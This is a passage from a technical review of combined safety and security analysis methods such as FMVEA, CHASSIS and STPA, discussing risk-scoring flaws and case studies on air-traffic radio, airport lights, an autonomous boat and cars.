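Calibration would need data on how often attacks happen. Schmittner and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro put three decoy industrial systems on the internet, including a simulated water supply. The decoys recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, not counting automated ones. That figure describes equipment that anyone on the internet could find, not a test stand inside a factory. Schmittner and colleagues advise against using such figures in calculations for now. They also expect attack frequencies to change as attackers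 learn, so even a good calibration would need regular updates.

### Multiplying grades

A team still has to combine severity and probability to decide what to fix first. Chockalingam and colleagues describe FMVEA as ending with a risk number, which is the severity rating times the probability of the failure or attack. The test-stand example does not include this multiplication and gives severity only in words.

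Suppose a team numbers the four severity grades from 1 (insignificant) to 4 (catastrophic). For the insider, the risk numbers of the four rows are then 24, 18, 9 and 32. The order looks sensible, with the intercepted configuration first and the stolen login last. But it depends on how the team numbered the grades. Compare a catastrophic attack that scores 5 for probability with a critical one that scores 8:

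| Numbers for the severity grades | Catastrophic, probability 5 | Critical, probability 8 | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 8 = 24 | The critical attack |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 × 5 = 40 | 4 × 8 = 32 | The catastrophic attack |

Both numberings put the grades in the same order, and nobody's opinion of either attack has changed. The priority has changed anyway.

The reason, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), is that severity grades form an ordinal scale. They rank one thing above another but don't show by how much, just as finishing first rather than third in a race doesn't mean a runner was three times as fast. Arithmetic on such grades has no defined meaning, even though multiplying "high risk" by "moderate impact" looks reasonable once the words are replaced by 3 and 2.

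The objection also applies to addition, and so to FMVEA's attack score. A motivation of 3 with capabilities of 1 counts the same as two 2s only because the grades are numbered 1, 2 and 3. There are 19 combinations of the four grades that add up to 8. The insider on the internal connection and the hacker on the GSM link have two of these combinations, so they get the same score even though they attack different equipment.

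Adding the grades is partly defensible. If each step on a scale stood for roughly the same multiple, say ten times as often, adding grades would amount to multiplying the quantities behind them. Krisper describes HARA's severity, exposure and controllability scales as logarithmic in this way, though still ordinal. FMVEA's factors are harder to read this way, because it is unclear what quantity would be ten times larger for a "main target". Even if they were logarithmic, the last step should be to add the severity grade rather than multiply by it.

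Poor scoring can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example in which one fuel leak releases an ounce five times an hour and another releases ten pounds once a week. A US military standard's risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each pair of grades, rates the weekly leak high and the frequent one only medium, even though the frequent leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

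Krisper proposes replacing ordinal grades with estimates of real quantities, given as ranges where they are uncertain. This would be an improvement if the numbers were available. They are easy to get for leaking fuel, but for a disgruntled insider at one factory they have to be guessed, and a wide range may not help much. It seems more reasonable to treat FMVEA's scores as a rough first sort, and to read the severity and the attack score side by side without multiplying them.

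The car industry has moved in a similar direction. Ordinary FMEA traditionally ranks failures by a risk priority number (RPN), the product of three ratings from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how likely it is to escape notice). The handbook that AIAG, the American car industry's standards group, now shares with its German counterpart replaces the RPN with tables of "action priority", according to AIAG's page *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*. A table avoids arithmetic on grades, but it can still put risks in the wrong order, as the fuel leaks show.

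### Causes that combine

FMVEA is based on FMEA and, like it, traces one cause at a time. Schmittner and colleagues warn that it could therefore miss multi-stage attacks, especially when an attacker has to break into one system to reach another.

Row 3 shows how this happens. The stolen login details cause no immediate damage, so their severity is insignificant. But they let the attacker into the measurement device. If that access extended to the device's settings, the theft would be the first step in something like the catastrophic attack in row 4, yet sorting the table by severity would put the theft at the bottom. Like SAHARA, FMVEA has no step for linking one entry to another. Schmittner and colleagues suggest supporting FMVEA with fault trees and attack trees, diagrams that start from an accident or an attacker's goal and branch down to the combinations of events that could lead to it.

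The scoring also covers only human attackers. A virus that spreads by itself has no motivation to rate. Analysts can rate the people who wrote it, but they learn little from that about the risk to a factory the virus reaches by chance. The omission is awkward because Schmittner and colleagues open their paper with Stuxnet and Duqu, two pieces of malicious software, as evidence that industrial systems are vulnerable.

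Biernath, Dürrwang and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology for a combined Safety and Security Analysis based on Classic HAZOPs*, say that FMVEA provides no procedure for finding failures and threats. That seems too harsh, because applying the six STRIDE categories to each component is a procedure, though it helps less with finding the vulnerabilities behind the threats. But Torkildson (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, reports that analysts found fewer hazards with FMVEA than with two other methods.

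Biernath and colleagues also consider FMVEA unsuitable for early development, because analysts must know a system's defects before they can start. Schmittner and colleagues recommend it for that stage. The test stand example suggests that both are partly right. To identify the threat modes and their effects, the team needed only a list of functions, devices and connections, which is available early. But to fill in the vulnerability column, it had to know that the devices don't verify each other's identity, which designers often settle later.

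They also criticize the core of the method. FMVEA lists a component's failure modes and threat modes in separate rows, and the team considers them together only when it assesses the damage. The table has no column for how a safety measure might help against an attack, or a security measure against a fault. FMVEA would not have revealed that the password on the ship's engine controls could lock out the crew in an emergency.

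### Adjusting the score for shared countermeasures

In *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026), three engineers at Bosch, try to include the influences between safety and security measures in the score. They list failure modes and threat modes together, as FMVEA does, and look for effects that both can cause. They then give each influence a correlation factor C, which ranges from 1, when one measure fully supports the other, to −1, when one works against the other.

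The factors change two of the three ratings in the ordinary RPN. With S for severity, O for occurrence and D for detection, and ΣC for the sum of all the factors that apply:

- corrected O = O − O × ΣC
- corrected D = D − D × ΣC
- RPN = S × corrected O × corrected D

Both corrected ratings are rounded down to a whole number and kept between 1 and 10. For example, a fault with S = 8, O = 3 and D = 6 has an RPN of 144. If a security measure would also catch half of these faults, the team might set C at 0.5. D then falls to 3 and the RPN to 72.

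Armato and colleagues find the factors by examining the chip's circuit diagram. They look at how much of the circuitry that can affect a given output is also within an attacker's reach, and how much harder a security measure makes it to control a given point from outside. This improves on FMVEA, where any such judgement would rest on opinion.

Their case study is a configuration register, a small memory that controls how a chip in a car's sensor behaves. One possible fault is an accidental write, which changes the settings. A parity check, which adds a bit to the data to reveal errors, catches only some of these writes. The register also has a lock against attackers, which blocks any write until it receives a secret key. Because the lock stops accidental writes too, Armato and colleagues treat this fault as fully covered. The lock also partly covers a fault in the logic that handles writing.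 The RPN falls for both faults, and they conclude that the separate safety analysis overestimated these risks and that designers can omit some additional measures.

The insight about the lock is good, and a team that kept safety and security apart could easily have missed it. The formula is less convincing because it rounds down, which always favours the lower risk. With D = 6, a factor of 0.01 gives 5.94, which becomes 5, so a negligible benefit takes off a whole point. A factor of −0.01 gives 6.06, which becomes 6, so the harm disappears from the score. The formula also adds the factors, so two measures at 0.5 each count as complete protection even if both catch the same half of the faults.

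The RPN also brings back the problem of multiplying grades, and the correction adds to it by taking percentages of them. Krisper also objects that better detection lowers the RPN without making the hazard less severe. This objection applies to the case study, where the entire improvement comes from the detection rating.

Armato and colleagues say they validated their factors by injecting faults and attacks into a circuit. But the factors in the case study come from analysing the circuit's structure, and the paper leaves the comparison with dynamic simulations to future work. Armato and colleagues also acknowledge that accurate factors take a lot of expert time and specialised tools, particularly early in a design. The method needs a circuit whose gates a program can count and trace.

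## CHASSIS: misuse cases for accidents and attacks

CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) starts from what people do with a system, so a team can use it before anyone has chosen the system's parts. The team describes each activity and then asks how it could go wrong, whether by accident or through an attack. CHASSIS belongs to ReqSec, a joint project of two Norwegian universities, which is described on the University of Bergen's *Christian Raspotnig* page. The draft *CHASSIS guideline* (Raspotnig, Karpati and Katta, 2012) explains how to apply the method.

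### Three stages

Torkildson divides CHASSIS into three stages with eight steps between them:

1. Eliciting functional requirements. The team draws the system's use cases, writes each one out in steps, and draws the messages that pass between the system's parts.
2. Eliciting safety and security requirements. The team applies HAZOP guide words to the use cases, draws the resulting misuse cases, writes them out, and draws how each harm unfolds. It also looks for ways to prevent the harm.
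3. Specifying the requirements. The team summarises each harm in a HAZOP table and writes the safety or security requirements that follow from it.

Cioroaica and colleagues point out that, for an existing system, the team can often take the material for the first stage from the design documents.

The method produces a lot of paperwork, and publications about it use many abbreviations:

| Artefact | Abbreviation | What it records |
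|---|---|---|
| Use case diagram | D-UC | Who uses the system, and for what |
| Textual use case | T-UC | The steps, the alternatives and exceptions, the assumptions, and the conditions before and after |
| Sequence diagram | SD | The messages between people and components, in order |
| Misuse case diagram | D-MUC | Possible harms, who or what causes them, and the use cases they threaten |
| Textual misuse case | T-MUC | The steps of one harm, the points where someone could stop it, the assumptions, and a profile of the misuser |
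| Misuse sequence diagram | MUSD | The steps of an attack through the system |
| Failure sequence diagram | FSD | A fault and its effects on the other components and on people |
| HAZOP table | – | The cause, consequence and hazard, with recommendations |

The three kinds of sequence diagram show the people and components across the top, and time runs down the page. An arrow from one column to another is a message. Analysts draw normal behaviour in black and failures or attackers' actions in red.

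### A radio message that nobody hears

Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl evaluated CHASSIS at two companies that supply air-traffic systems (*Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, 2018). Their 2017 addendum to that paper describes the sessions in detail. At the first company, two engineers analysed a radio system that air-traffic controllers use to talk to pilots.

Raspotnig had drafted a use case called "transmit radio message", which the engineers corrected. When the controller presses a button, the controller's radio client turns the voice into digital packets, sets the frequency and sends the packets to a server. The server passes them to the right radio, which converts them to an analogue signal and sends it to the antenna. The textual use case also records the precondition that the channel is free and the assumption that the controller will notice if the system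 fails.

The engineers then applied guide words, first combining "late" with "transmit". They discussed whether their system could delay a message at all and changed the guide word to "no", which gave them the misuse case "communication failure". When the researchers asked for more failures, one engineer suggested "double transmission". The channel is simplex (it can carry only one transmission at a time), so if the controller and a flight crew press their buttons together, the crew may miss an instruction. The engineer considered this harder to deal with than an ordinary communication failure. The assumption in the use case suggests that this is because no component has failed, so the controller has no failure to notice.

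The failure sequence diagram showed the two transmissions starting side by side, which led the engineers to discuss how anyone could detect the overlap. They recorded three mitigations in the textual misuse case:

- Another crew on the channel hears the double transmission and tells the controller or the first crew. This works because aircraft radio uses amplitude modulation (AM), on which a listener hears a tone along with the message.
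- The receiver detects the overlap and informs the voice communication system. This assumes that the two transmissions start at least a few milliseconds apart.
- A procedure requires people to transmit again after a certain time.

The last artefact was the HAZOP table, which had one row:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Voice communication system |
| Parameter | Safety-related messages from the controller to the flight crew |
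| Guide word | No |
| Cause | Both start transmitting at the same time on a simplex channel |
| Consequence | The crew does not receive the instruction or follow it in time, and the controller does not know |
| Hazard | Two aircraft on a collision course, or one flying towards an obstacle |
| Recommendation | The three mitigations |

A lost message is not dangerous by itself, so to fill in the hazard column the engineers had to describe what it could lead to in the larger system of controllers, crews and aircraft.

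The published example ends with the recommendations. For illustration, the second recommendation might become the requirement "the voice communication system shall alert the controller when two transmissions overlap". The requirement would also need a limit on false alarms, because the engineers were worried that detecting overlaps could create new hazards.

### The same channel under attack

The engineers then looked for attacks on the same use cases, this time using the guide word "other". They found three misuse cases: impersonating the controller, regularly causing double transmissions, and blocking normal communication. They examined how each one affects confidentiality, integrity and availability, three of the properties that STRIDE threats violate.

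The second attack is the earlier accident, an unnoticed double transmission, done on purpose. In the textual misuse case, the accident happens because the controller and the crew both start and stop transmitting at the same time. An attacker with a transmitter doesn't have to wait for that coincidence. Transmitting again works well after an accident but poorly against an attacker, who will simply interfere again. A detector for overlapping transmissions could help in both cases, and Raspotnig and colleagues observed that the engineers did bring it over from the safety assessment as a way to notice attacks.

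The engineers chose the impersonation for the misuse sequence diagram. They imagined an outsider with a separate radio giving instructions to a flight crew, and worked out how the outsider could keep the real controller from noticing or taking back control. They also discussed how the controller might detect the deception. The session was too short to complete the diagram, so the researchers sketched it and finished it afterwards.

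### What CHASSIS merges

In a misuse case diagram, whoever or whatever causes the harm is a "misactor". In the radio session, the misactors included a faulty communication channel, a controller and a crew who pressed their buttons at the wrong moment, and an insider who wanted to block the controller. CHASSIS gives faults and attackers the same role in the same kind of diagram, whereas FMVEA has different columns for them. People who have learned to read CHASSIS diagrams of accidents can therefore read its diagrams of attacks, and vice versa.

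The merging is incomplete. Both companies made separate diagrams for safety and security, one after the other. Torkildson's team, which applied CHASSIS to an autonomous boat, also drew separate diagrams, then made a final one that included the mitigations.

After finding mitigations, the experts compare them with one another and with the criteria for an acceptable system, because a measure against one harm can make another worse. Suppose the security experts want aircraft radios to accept only messages with a valid code. This would stop an impostor, but a radio would also reject a genuine instruction if interference had damaged its code, causing the communication failure that the safety experts want to prevent. Drawing both harms as sequences makes the conflict fairly easy to see, because genuine instructions must also pass the code check.

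This is an advantage over SAHARA and FMVEA, neither of which includes such a comparison. But someone still has to notice the conflict, and the evaluation doesn't show how well people do this, because neither company's session got as far as weighing safety measures against security measures.

### No risk rating

CHASSIS has no scale for ranking harms by importance, and nothing equivalent to SAHARA's SecL or FMVEA's attack probability. The HAZOP table has a column for risk, but the radio engineers left it empty.

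The engineers still had to choose which misuse case to analyse further, and they did so by debate. One considered double transmission the most critical because it was the hardest to detect and mitigate. The other objected that several other communication failures could also go undetected, but agreed to continue with double transmission. Debate works well for choosing among three misuse cases but would work poorly for a hundred.

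Informal judgements of likelihood are also hard to check later. One of the radio engineers suggested that an insider could not block the controller because of the knowledge and equipment needed. That may well be right, but SAHARA would have required a grade for each, which a security specialist could then dispute. The CHASSIS diagram shows only an insider and a misuse case. The team could have written down its reasons in the misuser profile field of the textual misuse case, but it skipped that document for lack of time.

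Torkildson suggests finding the hazards with CHASSIS and then using FMVEA's scores to compare some of them. A team that does this also inherits the scores' problems, so there is a case for leaving the risk column empty until someone has a good reason to fill it in.

### The evaluation at two suppliers

The 2018 evaluation examined whether the same basic concepts can serve both safety and security, and whether CHASSIS is easy to use and useful. The two radio engineers had 25 and 15 years of experience in the IT industry. Both knew safety assessment well, but neither had used HAZOP in practice, and their experience with security assessment was limited to having tried it.

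The second company supplies systems that control airport lights. Three engineers took part, with 22, 20 and 10 years of experience. They too knew more about safety than about security. Raspotnig had again prepared the use case and sequence diagram. The engineers immediately noticed that the diagram wrongly included servers that their configuration didn't have.

The engineers analysed how a controller adjusts the runway lights. The guide words "no" and "late" led to two misuse cases, one in which the lights don't change and one in which they change too late. The engineers added the conditions that would make either failure dangerous, such as poor visibility and an aircraft on final approach. They then drew a failure sequence for the delayed change, discussing what the system, the controller and the crew would each do if they recognised the failure.

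In the security assessment, they considered an insider who switches off the runway lights, either from a substation on the airfield or through the airport's computer network. One engineer pointed out that the last ten seconds before touchdown are the most critical. They were unsure what colour to draw the arrow for the attack's final step, from the lights to the flight crew. Lights that go off on command are behaving normally, so the arrow should be black, yet this step endangers the aircraft. The notation has no clear rule for this case, and the same problem would arise in any attack that uses a system's ordinary functions.

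Both groups spent much less time on security than on safety:

| Activity | Radio system | Airport lights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: misuse case diagram | 17 min | 26 min |
| Safety: failure sequence diagram | 12 min | 33 min |
| Safety: textual misuse case | 27 min | Skipped |
| Safety: total | 64 min | 66 min |
| Security: misuse case diagrams | 23 min | Under 10 min |
| Security: misuse sequence diagrams | 10 min | 19 min |
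| Security: textual misuse case | Skipped | Skipped |
| Security: total | About 35 min | 34 min |

The combined method plausibly saved time at the airport-lights company, where the engineers reused what they had learned about the system. The two kinds of diagram took them 59 minutes for safety and less than half of that for security. But the radio engineers spent 29 minutes on these diagrams for safety and 33 for security, even though the researchers only sketched the last one. Their security assessment was shorter overall because it left out the textual misuse case and the HAZOP table. Safety came first at each company, so any saving reflects both knowledge of the system and practice in drawing the diagrams.

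Four of the five engineers filled in a questionnaire with 24 statements, grading their agreement from 1 to 5. They agreed most strongly that CHASSIS helped them discuss the system and reach a common understanding of it. They also found it easy to learn and said they would consider using it again. No statement about the parts of the method they had tried received a negative score. In their written answers, the radio engineers worried that the diagrams might become too complex for complicated cases. One of the airport-lights engineers warned that the method could take too much time unless the company merged it with its existing analyses.

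Raspotnig and colleagues conclude that CHASSIS is easy to use and that handling safety and security together lets a team reuse techniques, information and knowledge. This fairly describes two short sessions, but the conditions favoured the method. Its inventors prepared the use cases, explained the notation and helped to run the discussion. A company that applied CHASSIS without this help would probably find it harder to use. No comparison group analysed the same systems with separate safety and security methods, so the evaluation can't show that CHASSIS finds more hazards or costs less.

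The radio session also took place in March 2012, before the draft guideline of November 2012 and before *Enhancing CHASSIS* (Raspotnig, Katta and colleagues, 2013) revised the method. The evaluation published in 2018 still called for better documentation, with more detailed guidance on the process and on how to relate safety and security requirements to functional requirements.

### Tracing a requirement back to a harm

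A requirement such as "alert the controller when two transmissions overlap" does not include the reason for it. Years later, an engineer simplifying the radio software may not know that the alert exists because of a possible collision, or that it also helps against an attacker. The engineer might remove it as a nuisance.

*Requirements Management in a Combined Process for Safety and Security Assessments* (Katta, Raspotnig and colleagues, 2013) presents an approach called SaTrAP to prevent this. SaTrAP defines which artefacts a project produces during development and assessment, which relations between them the project team should record, and how to extract the links. The links should show how and why each requirement arose, and which other requirements a change to it would affect. The researchers built a prototype tool and tried it on a remote tower, a facility from which controllers manage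 an airport at a distance.

CHASSIS suits this kind of tracing because each artefact builds on an earlier one. In the radio example, links could run from the alert to the second mitigation, then to the double-transmission misuse case, and then to the use case "transmit radio message". Another link could connect the alert to the attack that deliberately causes double transmissions. The radio engineers' HAZOP table already contained one such link, because its recommendation column listed the mitigations only by their numbers in the textual misuse case.

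Tracing links between requirements depends on complete textual misuse cases, but both companies dropped these first when time was short. Raspotnig and colleagues noticed that the airport-lights engineers mentioned assumptions, preconditions and details about the attacker that belonged in the textual misuse cases. They recommend recording these during the discussion so they aren't lost.

In *Investigating fulfilment of traceability requirements in a combined process*, Katta, Raspotnig and colleagues (2015) later compared CHASSIS and SaTrAP with the requirements of air-traffic regulations and standards. Tracing is part of how a supplier in that industry shows a regulator that its system is safe.

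### Who is in the room

The main objection to CHASSIS is that its results depend on who takes part. Torkildson considers CHASSIS more reliant on expert judgement than FMVEA and warns that a second group might not reproduce the first group's results. Cioroaica and colleagues also rate its repeatability as low. The use cases and guide words give the analysis some structure, but people can interpret them differently.

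In the airport-lights session, the engineers could apply the guide word "other" to "adjustment of runway lights" in three ways: some other adjustment of the lights, the adjustment of some other lights, or adjustment by someone other than the controller. Each reading suggested different attacks, so a group that thought of only one would have missed the rest. Raspotnig and colleagues propose generating a list of all such combinations, possibly by computer. That would make the search more complete, though people would still have to recognise which combinations are dangerous.

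The choice of use cases matters just as much. Torkildson notes that the later steps become difficult if a use case is too broad, and a harm unconnected with any use case may never come up. One of the airport-lights engineers was not convinced that CHASSIS found risks better than an ordinary FMEA, because nothing in it seemed to ensure that a team had found them all. The engineer suggested going through the full list of requirements and considering every one relevant to safety or security, and also wanted the analysis to note problems in other suppliers' equipment, which a use case for one company's product can easily leave out.

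Raspotnig and colleagues see involving many people as the purpose of the method. Modern safety-critical systems span organisations and fields of expertise, so they argue that safety specialists, security specialists and developers can't analyse them alone. The people who operate a system also need to take part, and they can correct a drawing of their own work more easily than a table of failure modes. The sessions give this argument some support, because two of the most useful contributions, the tone on an AM channel and the ten seconds before touchdown, came from knowledge of aviation that no list of guide words contains.

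Variation between groups is also partly a benefit, because a second group may find hazards that the first one missed. But a company usually pays for only one group, and its managers can't tell from the finished diagrams what another group would have added.

The evaluation did not really test whether bringing different groups together helps. All five participants were engineers at the suppliers, and none was a controller, a pilot or a security specialist. The airport-lights engineers thought the failure sequence diagram would be a good way to discuss the scenario with controllers and flight crews. During their safety assessment, one of them mentioned a malicious act against the controller, but neither the other engineers nor the researchers followed it up.

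## How the three methods compare in use

The engineers at the two air-traffic suppliers tried only CHASSIS, so their sessions can't show whether another method would have worked better for them. Other researchers have applied several co-analysis methods to the same system. Their studies are small and measure less than their summary tables suggest, but they show that analysts find different harms depending on whether they start from a system's parts, its commands or its users' activities.

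### Three analyses of one boat

Torkildson's team analysed Revolt, a three-metre model of a concept ship, made in 2014 for the ship-classification company DNV GL. Revolt was meant to become autonomous, but at the time an operator controlled it remotely, and it lacked the sensors and functions to track other objects.

The team used FMVEA first, then System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with its security extension, STPA-Sec, and CHASSIS last. In STPA and STPA-Sec, analysts look for commands that would be dangerous if given, withheld or badly timed, and then for the faults or attacks that could make that happen.

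| Method | What the team examined | A hazard it found | An attack it found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | The embedded computer | The communication link fails | Someone jams the wireless link | 55 |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Four commands: position, speed, course and access to the boat's systems | The operator sets a route and launch position while the dock is dispatching other ships | Jammed Wi-Fi delays a speed command from shore | 105 |
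| CHASSIS | One use case: operating and monitoring the boat remotely | The operator starts before completing the safety procedures, feedback lags, and commands take effect too late | Someone uses a weakness in the communication system to modify system files | 82.5 |

With FMVEA, the team mostly found failures of single parts. With STPA, it found dangerous interactions that can occur even when every part is working properly, such as the clash between the operator and the dock. CHASSIS was best for harms that depend on the order in which people act.

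Jamming appears in two of the analyses. In FMVEA, the team treats it as a threat to one component and works forward to its effects. In STPA, the team starts from the speed command, considers what happens if it arrives late, and reaches jamming as one possible cause. A slow operator could cause the same delay, so the STPA team has a reason to look for a remedy that covers both causes.

STPA-Sec can miss badly encrypted stored data. The team had listed "loss of information" among the accidents to prevent, but the method leads analysts to information through the variables that control the boat, and bad encryption may affect none of these. With FMVEA, analysts check every component they list for information disclosure, because it is one of the STRIDE threats.

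Torkildson concludes that STPA and CHASSIS help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but supports this with examples and does not count the hazards found with each method. The examples are good evidence that analysts find different hazards with different methods, but weaker evidence that they find more with one method than another.

### What the hours measure

The totals in the table are sums of the hours for the activities that Torkildson lists. The STPA total includes 23 hours spent on identifying mitigations. Cioroaica and colleagues evidently counted the hours the same way, because they report that STPA took almost twice as much effort as FMVEA, and that CHASSIS took roughly 50% more than FMVEA.

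Those ratios are misleading, partly because the three analyses did not cover the same parts of the system. The team applied FMVEA only to the embedded computer, which it chose because the other components connect to it in some way. A full FMVEA would also have needed rows for the microcontrollers and sensors. The FMVEA hours also include 10 for rating risks, which the other two methods don't do, but none for mitigations. Without the 23 hours for STPA and the 15 hours for the final CHASSIS diagram with mitigations, the totals are 55 hours for FMVEA, 82 for SAHARA and 67.5 for CHASSIS, and the gap between FMVEA and CHASSIS shrinks from 27.5 hours to 12.5.

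The fixed order also matters because the team had already analysed the boat twice when it reached CHASSIS. That experience probably saved time, so CHASSIS might have taken longer if it had come first. It may also have helped the team think of hazards, which would make CHASSIS look more productive than it is. In the conference slides, Torkildson acknowledges that the efforts are hard to compare directly because the methods start from such different inputs, but neither the slides nor the paper discusses the order.

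Using separate teams can keep one method from influencing the results of another. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* compares two other co-analysis methods on a conceptual autonomous ship, with a different team applying each method independently. But with only one team per method, differences in the results could come from the people rather than the methods. A convincing comparison would need several teams per method, and nobody appears to have done this for SAHARA, FMVEA or CHASSIS.

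The closest comparison is an experiment on the safety techniques behind them. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more distinct software safety requirements, but analysts with little experience needed more time for it. These results agree with the boat study's findings on STPA and FMEA. However, the experiment did not include attacks, so it doesn't show whether adding threat modes to FMEA would change the results.

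### Systems that learn

Torkildson considers none of the three methods sufficient for a highly intelligent autonomous system that can learn, because such a system is a "black box" that is harder to review, and its behaviour can change as it learns. A team would therefore have to keep verifying it after finishing the analysis. Torkildson expects STPA and CHASSIS to cope better than FMVEA, because the system's internal design doesn't change what happens at the operational level.

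Revolt did not learn, so this is an informed opinion rather than a result of the study. The two reasons also apply to different systems. A pedestrian detector that does not change between releases is still a black box, but it must be verified again only when the manufacturer sends out a new version, while a component that keeps training on the road would need continual verification.

### Two comparisons on cars

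*A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS* (Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on an automotive system. Three of the four researchers had helped introduce FMVEA the year before. They used six criteria: level of abstraction, comparability of repeated analyses, reuse of the results, scope, suitability for rating risk, and adaptability to a changing context.

According to the findings Torkildson reports, CHASSIS works at a higher level than FMVEA and suits the early phases, when little about the system is settled. FMVEA needs at least a list of elements and their connections to produce meaningful results. A CHASSIS team can also consider scenarios that don't arise from the system model, whereas an FMVEA team relies more on an accurate model. The warning that a second group might not reproduce a CHASSIS analysis also comes from this comparison.

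These findings support using both methods at different times. In a later article for *ERCIM News*, Schmittner, Ma and colleagues recommend different methods for different phases of development. They would repeat threat modelling in every phase, first to set general requirements, then to find flaws in the design, and finally to plan test attacks on the finished parts.

Cioroaica and colleagues are the only ones of these researchers to include SAHARA. They published ratings of the methods they had tried on the convoy of cars and left the detailed results to a separate report:

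| | SAHARA | FMVEA | CHASSIS | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the material needed | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Rates risks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Requires domain expertise | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeatability | High | High | Low | Low |
| Effort | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The repeatability row is a judgement that Cioroaica and colleagues introduce with "we think", and they did not have a second team repeat an analysis. They reason that SAHARA and FMVEA prescribe every step, so different people should reach similar results. They expect results from STPA to vary the most. Torkildson agrees with them about FMVEA and CHASSIS but expects different analysts to get comparable results from STPA.

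The high rating for SAHARA is doubtful. Its formula returns the same SecL for the same grades, but people choose the grades. The infotainment team, for example, chose a questionable T = 3 for stolen call logs, and another team could easily have given the safety engineers a different list of threats. SAHARA also gives little guidance on where to look for threats, which should make its results less repeatable.

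The effort ratings are also judgements. SAHARA's "medium" is not based on measured hours, although the ratings for the other three methods match the order of the boat totals.

The two studies disagree about which method can be started earlier. Cioroaica and colleagues say FMVEA can, because it needs so little material, while Torkildson favors CHASSIS. Both can be right, depending on the project. A supplier adapting an existing product has a parts list from the first day and can start with FMVEA, but a company planning a new service may be able to start sooner with CHASSIS, because it may know what its customers will do long before it knows what equipment they will use.

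### A test against a real attack

*Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service* (Lee and Madnick, 2021) compares CHASSIS with "cybersafety", a method based on STPA. It analyses over-the-air software updates to a fleet of driverless taxis. Cybersafety led to 44 design requirements and produced more results than CHASSIS in every category.

Lee and Madnick then checked the cybersafety and CHASSIS requirements against a known attack, in which two security researchers, Miller and Valasek, took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes through its infotainment system. The cybersafety requirements addressed every weakness on Lee and Madnick's list, but the CHASSIS requirements missed some.

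This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Lee and Madnick used cybersafety, a method they had developed, to analyse the Jeep and draw up the list of weaknesses. Cybersafety looks for missing controls and feedback, including in management and regulation, so a method that looks for the same things was likely to match the list. A fairer test would take the list from an independent investigation of the attack.

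Their account of CHASSIS's strengths is more useful, since they had no stake in the method. By following an attacker through each stage of handling information, they worked out layered defences, with specific ways to prevent or detect an attack at each important component. The diagrams were also easy to explain to others. They suggest using CHASSIS after cybersafety, to work out requirements for individual components.

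### Which analysis comes first

Chockalingam and colleagues classify SAHARA and four other methods in their survey as sequential, meaning that the safety and security assessments follow a set order. They classify only FMVEA and CHASSIS as non-sequential.

The methods differ more in the order they prescribe for safety and security analysis than in the order people follow. Both air-traffic suppliers began with safety, although CHASSIS did not require it. SAHARA sends the most critical threats back to the safety team at the end, so its safety analysis isn't finished when the security analysis begins.

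Some evidence suggests that the order of the safety and security analyses affects the results. In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) returned to Revolt and did the security analysis first. Their diagram of the boat's data flows was no longer limited to data that directly controls the boat, so it included links such as the 4G connection. They found more communications that needed protection, including those between the embedded computer and the microcontrollers, and compromising any of them could lead to an unsafe command. They conclude that starting with security reveals more safety risks.

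The conclusion is plausible, but the effect of the order can't be separated from two other changes: the team was analysing the same boat for the second time, and the data-flow diagram was a new technique. The diagram by itself had revealed five threats that STPA-Sec had missed, compared with two for misuse cases and one for attack trees. Torkildson and colleagues recommend security analysis both before and after safety analysis. A SAHARA team could do something similar by sketching the data flows before the HARA, which would show the safety engineers connections they might otherwise leave out.

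Chockalingam and colleagues also sort the methods by how much of a risk assessment each one covers. Risk identification means finding the risks, risk analysis means understanding them and estimating their level, and risk evaluation means comparing that level with a criterion to decide what to do. Their table lists SAHARA as covering only identification, while Cioroaica and colleagues say it includes a risk rating.

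The survey's table is probably wrong to leave SAHARA unticked for risk analysis. SAHARA's SecL is an estimate of the level of risk, and Chockalingam and colleagues describe the steps that produce it. They also write that five of the seven methods include risk analysis, but their table ticks only four, and SAHARA is most likely the fifth.

### Whether merging hides conflicts

In *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements*, published before any of the three methods, Eames and Moffett (1999) warned that combining safety and security analysis could reduce developers' understanding of the system and prevent a thorough analysis of either property. They added that it could hide the conflicts between requirements that it was meant to resolve.

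Analysing safety and security together can hide a conflict between them. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a door. People can't escape a fire if the door is locked, but a burglar can walk in if it is unlocked. Suppose a safety team writes "the door must open from the inside without a key" and a security team writes "the door must stay locked at night". Anyone who reads both requirements can see that they may clash. A single team might go straight to a compromise, such as a key in a glass box beside the door, and record only that. A later reader would not learn that the team had traded some safety for some security, or that a better lock could have provided both.

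Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 techniques for modelling safety and security together, and their results partly support the objection. One technique, the component fault tree, can mix failures and attacks without marking which is which. This lets engineers keep using their existing tools, but according to Kolb and colleagues, it prevents engineers from studying trade-offs between safety and security. None of the 14 had a construct introduced specifically to represent how safety and security interact.

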